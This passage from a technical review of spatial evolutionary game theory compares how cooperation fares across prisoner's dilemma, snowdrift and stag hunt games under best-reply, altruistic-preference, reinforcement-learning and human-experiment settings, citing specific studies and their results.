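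*Role-separating ordering in social dilemmas controlled by topological frustration* (2017) objects that the analogy with magnets is inexact, because no magnet has energies in the order T > R > S > P. That is correct for the four payoffs taken one by one, but a player's best reply doesn't depend on the condition R > S, which compares the results of two different choices by the neighbour. Without that condition, the two models match. Frustration is still a real limit, because strategies can't alternate perfectly on a lattice with triangles, where at least two of any three mutual neighbours must play the same strategy.

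In the stag hunt region, players do best by matching their neighbours, much as spins align in an ordinary magnet. A player at a step in the border between cooperators and defectors has two neighbours of each kind and scores 2 + 2S by cooperating or 2T by defecting. Cooperators therefore advance if S > T − 1, whatever mixture the population started from. Game theorists call the winning strategy risk-dominant because it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

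Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, computed diagrams for best reply without harmful changes on lattices, random networks, small worlds and networks with hubs. When half the players cooperated at the start, the diagrams were practically the same for every network and for a well-mixed population, except for slightly different steps in the snowdrift region. Everyone defected in the prisoner's dilemma.

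The starting mixture did reveal an effect of geometry. When a third of a well-mixed population cooperates at the start, cooperation wins in a quarter of the stag hunt square. On lattices with four or six neighbours it won in half of the square, the part above S = T − 1. With eight neighbours some runs stopped at a mixture, because flat borders cannot move where

5(T − 1)/3 < S < 3(T − 1)/5.

Steps in a border between cooperators and defectors still move there, so the outcome depends on the shapes of the first clusters. In Roca and colleagues' example at T = 0.2 and S = −0.6, cooperators eventually filled a 100 × 100 lattice. The share of runs that stopped at a mixture of the two became negligible as the lattice grew. A lattice hurts cooperators, however, when they start with two thirds of the population.

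Roca and colleagues suspected that real economic agents behave more like these players than like imitators, and that networks therefore matter less in economic life than the copying models imply.

### Counting a neighbour's payoff

Best replies don't help cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma unless players care about someone else's payoff. In Szabó and Szolnoki (2011), *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*, each player gives weight 1 − Q to its own payoff and weight Q to its partner's. This is equivalent to a selfish player facing a changed game, with

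T′ = (1 − Q)T + QS  and  S′ = (1 − Q)S + QT.

At low noise, the chequerboard occupies the region where T′ > 1 and S′ > 0. Elsewhere, the border between full cooperation and full defection is S′ = T′ − 1, or S = T − 1/(1 − 2Q) for Q below one half. The table gives the shares of the prisoner's dilemma square (T from 1 to 2, S from −1 to 0) that follow from these lines.

| Weight on the partner, Q | Everyone cooperates | Chequerboard | Everyone defects |
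|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1/5 | 15% | 29% | 56% |
| 1/3 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the stamp swap, players give weight 1 − Q to their own payoff and Q to their partner's. Sending a stamp lowers the sender's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, so players cooperate if b/c > (1 − Q)/Q. With b = 3 and c = 1, they cooperate if Q is above 1/4.

At Q = 1/2 partners value their joint income, so the outcome depends only on S + T. Everyone cooperates when this sum is below 2, and the chequerboard forms when it is above 2, so the population always reaches the highest total payoff. More altruism can do harm. At Q = 1 players consider only their partners' income, which exchanges the roles of S and T, and for S > 1 and T < 0 the lattice can again end in mutual defection. Szabó and Szolnoki compare this to O. Henry's story of a couple who each sell a treasured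 possession to buy a gift to go with the other's.

A 2010 study by Szabó and colleagues had found a similar diagram with a different update rule. A random pair of neighbours tried new strategies together and favoured changes that raised their total score. At low noise, a lone defector raises its pair's total if 4T + S > 5, and a lone cooperator among defectors does so if T + 4S > 0. These conditions set the edges of the chequerboard region for Q = 1/5. On the line S = 0 at K = 0.25, chequerboard order appeared above T = 1.41, whereas under imitation cooperators had died out by T = 1.074.

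Would selfish players drive out the considerate ones? Szabó, Szolnoki and Czakó (2013), in *Coexistence of fraternity and egoism for spatial social dilemmas*, let players choose both a strategy and a character, either egoist or fraternal (Q = 1/2). Their low-noise diagram has four phases, each with equal numbers of the two characters:

- Cooperators of both characters mix at random where T < 1, S > T − 2 and S + T < 2.
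- Egoist defectors and fraternal cooperators form a chequerboard where T > 1 and S lies between −T and T.
- Fraternal defectors and egoist cooperators form a chequerboard where S > T and S + T > 2.
- Defectors of both characters mix at random in the remaining games, where S is strongly negative.

The egoist–fraternal chequerboard covers the whole prisoner's dilemma square, but its cooperators fare badly. In Axelrod's game, with T = 2 and S = −0.5, an egoist defector earns 8 and a fraternal cooperator loses 2. The cooperator stays because it values the joint income, half of which is 3. The model measures success by what players value, not what they earn, so it cannot show that fraternal people would survive if income decided who reproduced.

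### Players who learn from their own payoffs

Players who learn need only their own experience, whereas players who choose a best reply must know the payoffs and see their neighbours' strategies. Amaral, Wardil and colleagues (2016) studied a simple form of learning in *Stochastic win-stay-lose-shift strategy with dynamic aspirations in evolutionary social dilemmas*. Their players tend to keep their strategy if they earn as much as their average neighbour and to change it otherwise. Cooperation persisted on square lattices and on networks with hubs, but it spread through neighbours' neighbours rather than through the compact clusters that protect imitating cooperators.

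Most recent work uses Q-learning, in which a player keeps an estimate Q of what each action is worth in each situation. (It has nothing to do with the weight Q above.) After every round the player updates the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + γ × best estimate for the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much future payoffs count. The player usually takes the action with the higher estimated value, but tries a random one with a small probability ε. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026) uses α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 as typical values on a 50 × 50 lattice. With γ = 0.9 the player looks about ten rounds ahead, so it can learn that defecting now leads to defection in later rounds. Imitators and best repliers cannot take this into account.

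For two players in a prisoner's dilemma, *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) shows regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and full defection in the plane of the learning parameters α and γ. A T–S diagram for learners therefore holds for one choice of these parameters, as a diagram for the Fermi rule holds for one value of K. The review also reports that lattices help learners only if the neighbourhoods they interact with and learn from overlap.

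*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest map of the plane for players who learn. It places 400 players on a 20 × 20 von Neumann lattice, with T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1. Each player has its own small neural network, which takes the neighbours' past actions as input and is trained to favour whatever earned more. Training lasted 10,000 episodes of 20 rounds. The table gives the final share of cooperators at six points in the plane for these basic learners and for two versions with reputations.

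| Game | T, S | Basic learners | Learners who see reputations | Reputation also changes rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.1, −0.1 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.3, −0.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Snowdrift | 1.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Snowdrift | 1.3, 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 0.9, −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Stag hunt | 0.7, −0.3 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

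The basic learners behave much like players who choose best replies. They all defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and half of them cooperate in the snowdrift game. This fraction doesn't show whether they formed a chequerboard, because x* is also 0.5 at both snowdrift points. The stag hunt figures are also hard to interpret, because both stag hunt games lie exactly on the line S = T − 1, where best replies favour neither strategy and small biases in training could decide the result.

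In the version with rewards, each player learns to rate its neighbours, and a player with a bad rating keeps only part of its payoff. If neighbours rate defectors at 0 and cooperators at 1, the temptation shrinks while the reward for cooperation stays the same, so the game moves left in the plane. Cooperators survived at temptations as high as 2. At S = −0.33 the ratings protected them much less, and cooperators went from thriving to dying out as T rose from 1.30 to 1.37.

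Several studies of learning players cover only the line S = 0. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that cooperation among Q-learners never falls to zero, however large the temptation, and rises as more sites are left empty. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) reports chequerboard-like patterns on a von Neumann lattice when reputation has a moderate influence.

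Cooperation at S = 0 and high T is weak evidence about true prisoner's dilemmas. When S = 0, a player surrounded by defectors earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects, so it loses nothing by cooperating. Among Szabó and colleagues' best repliers, who do not learn, 22.65 per cent cooperated at S = 0 and high T. Among Ren and colleagues' basic learners, under 25 per cent cooperated at S = 0 and none did at S = −0.1.

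*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies T − R and P − S from 0 to 1 on a lattice whose players all use one policy. With R = 1 and P = 0, T runs from 1 to 2 and S from −1 to 0, which covers only the prisoner's dilemma square, although the paper describes this range as the full space of two-player dilemmas. Snowdrift games would need a negative P − S, and stag hunts a negative T − R.

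### People on lattices

Experiments can test the copying rules directly because they record every choice and the scores that preceded it. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) placed 400 people in groups of 16 on a wrapped 4 × 4 lattice, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours for 25 rounds. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, and ten got new ones each round. The lattice did not raise cooperation.

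The experimenters interpreted the choices as imitation of better-scoring neighbours, combined with spontaneous changes of strategy that were more frequent than many models assume. This supports something like the Fermi rule with frequent random switching, under which clusters dissolve. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a comment on the study, also attributes the lack of cooperation to people's exploratory moves, at least over the length of an experiment. In 2012, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people updated their strategies in the same way whether or not their neighbours were fixed. Simulated players who followed the measured rules did not benefit from being on a lattice.

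In *Social experiments in the mesoscale* (2010), Jelena Grujić and colleagues ran a larger test with 169 people on a 13 × 13 lattice, each with eight neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and everything else paid nothing, so T = 1.43 and S = 0. Cooperators hold most of the lattice with these payoffs in Nowak and May's model, but in the experiment cooperation declined to around 20 per cent.

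Some participants nearly always defected and a few nearly always cooperated. The experimenters called most of the rest moody conditional cooperators. After cooperating, these people were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. After defecting, they were likely to defect again whatever their neighbours had done.

*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) put players with this behaviour into simulations and found that the structure of the network no longer mattered. These players respond to their neighbours' actions and not to their neighbours' earnings, so a cluster's high earnings don't help its strategy spread. Their rule also does not depend on T or S. If people followed it unchanged in every game, the plane would have no phase boundaries, but measurements at T = 1.43 and S = 0 can't establish that they do.

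Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues tested the effect of hubs in 2012, using the same payoffs. They placed 625 people on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and another 604 on an uneven network with 2 to 16 neighbours each. Cooperation fell from about 60 to 35 per cent on both, according to *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016). The diagrams of Santos and colleagues, which show more cooperation on uneven networks, therefore do not match how people behaved at these payoffs. The diagrams depend on players copying high-scoring hubs, but the participants ignored their neighbours' payoffs.

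Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues compared all three experiments in 2014. They found no significant evidence for best-takes-over or for rules that compare two players' payoffs, but moody conditional cooperation fitted every data set. This goes against Traulsen and colleagues, who interpreted their own data as imitation.

*Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014), by Cimini and Sánchez, tested several ways players might adjust their habits, from payoff comparison to social influence. Only reinforcement learning, in which players become more likely to repeat actions that earned them high payoffs, led to stable moody conditional cooperation. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* offers a competing explanation, that players weigh their own gain against doing what others do.

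### A test of b/c > k

One experiment did find that a fixed network sustains cooperation. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), David Rand and colleagues varied the ratio of benefit to cost (b/c) and the number of neighbours (k), both between 2 and 6. In the plane, a ratio of 6 corresponds to T = 1.2, S = −0.2, and a ratio of 2 to T = 2, S = −1. Cooperation stayed high and stable when b/c exceeded k, and decayed when it didn't or when players changed places every round.

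The levels of cooperation that Rand and colleagues measured agree with the weak-selection boundary for death–birth updating on the line S + T = 1. They are weaker evidence that people update this way, since the experiment did not test the copying rule. Conditional cooperators might produce a similar pattern, because with few neighbours and a large benefit, a single cooperating partner makes up for the cost.

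Rand and colleagues suggested that earlier experiments had found no effect because their games did not meet the condition b/c > k. The earlier lattice games with S = 0 have no single b and c, but the general condition for cooperation, T − S < (k + 1)/(k − 1), still applies. Grujić and colleagues' game does not meet it, since T − S was 1.43 and the limit for eight neighbours is 1.29. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' game does, because they used four neighbours, for which the limit is 1.67. Ohtsuki and Nowak's formula predicts 83 per cent cooperators on that lattice, but the experiment found 35 per cent. The theory therefore agrees with experiments on one line of games but not at this nearby point, which has been tested with the most people.

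### People across the whole plane

In *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016) sampled all four regions by having 541 people play single games with changing partners, without a lattice. R was 10 and P was 5, while T took whole-number values from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10. After rescaling, these 121 games cover T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, the same area that Roca and colleagues simulated.

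An algorithm that groups similar players found four types, and 12 per cent of the participants fitted none of them.

| Type | Share | Cooperates when |
|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | S is at least T, so the partner can't come out ahead |
| Pessimist | 21% | S > 0, so the worst result of cooperating is the better one |
| Optimist | 20% | T < 1, so the best result of cooperating is the better one |
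| Trustful | 17% | nearly always |

If every type followed its rule exactly and the unclassified players chose at random, the plane would have five areas, each with a constant level of cooperation. Cooperation would be 23 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, 43 per cent in the stag hunt and 44 per cent in the snowdrift game. The diagonal S = T would divide the harmony game into two areas, with 94 per cent cooperation above the line and 64 per cent below.

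The lines T = 1 and S = 0 from the well-mixed diagram also appear in this map, but here they arise because optimists consider only T and pessimists only S. Neither type adjusts to how many others cooperate, so the snowdrift region has no gradient following x*, and the stag hunt region has no boundary that moves with the starting mixture. Envious players, who give up some of their own payoff to avoid earning less than their partner, produce the diagonal in the harmony region. None of the copying or best-reply diagrams has a boundary there.
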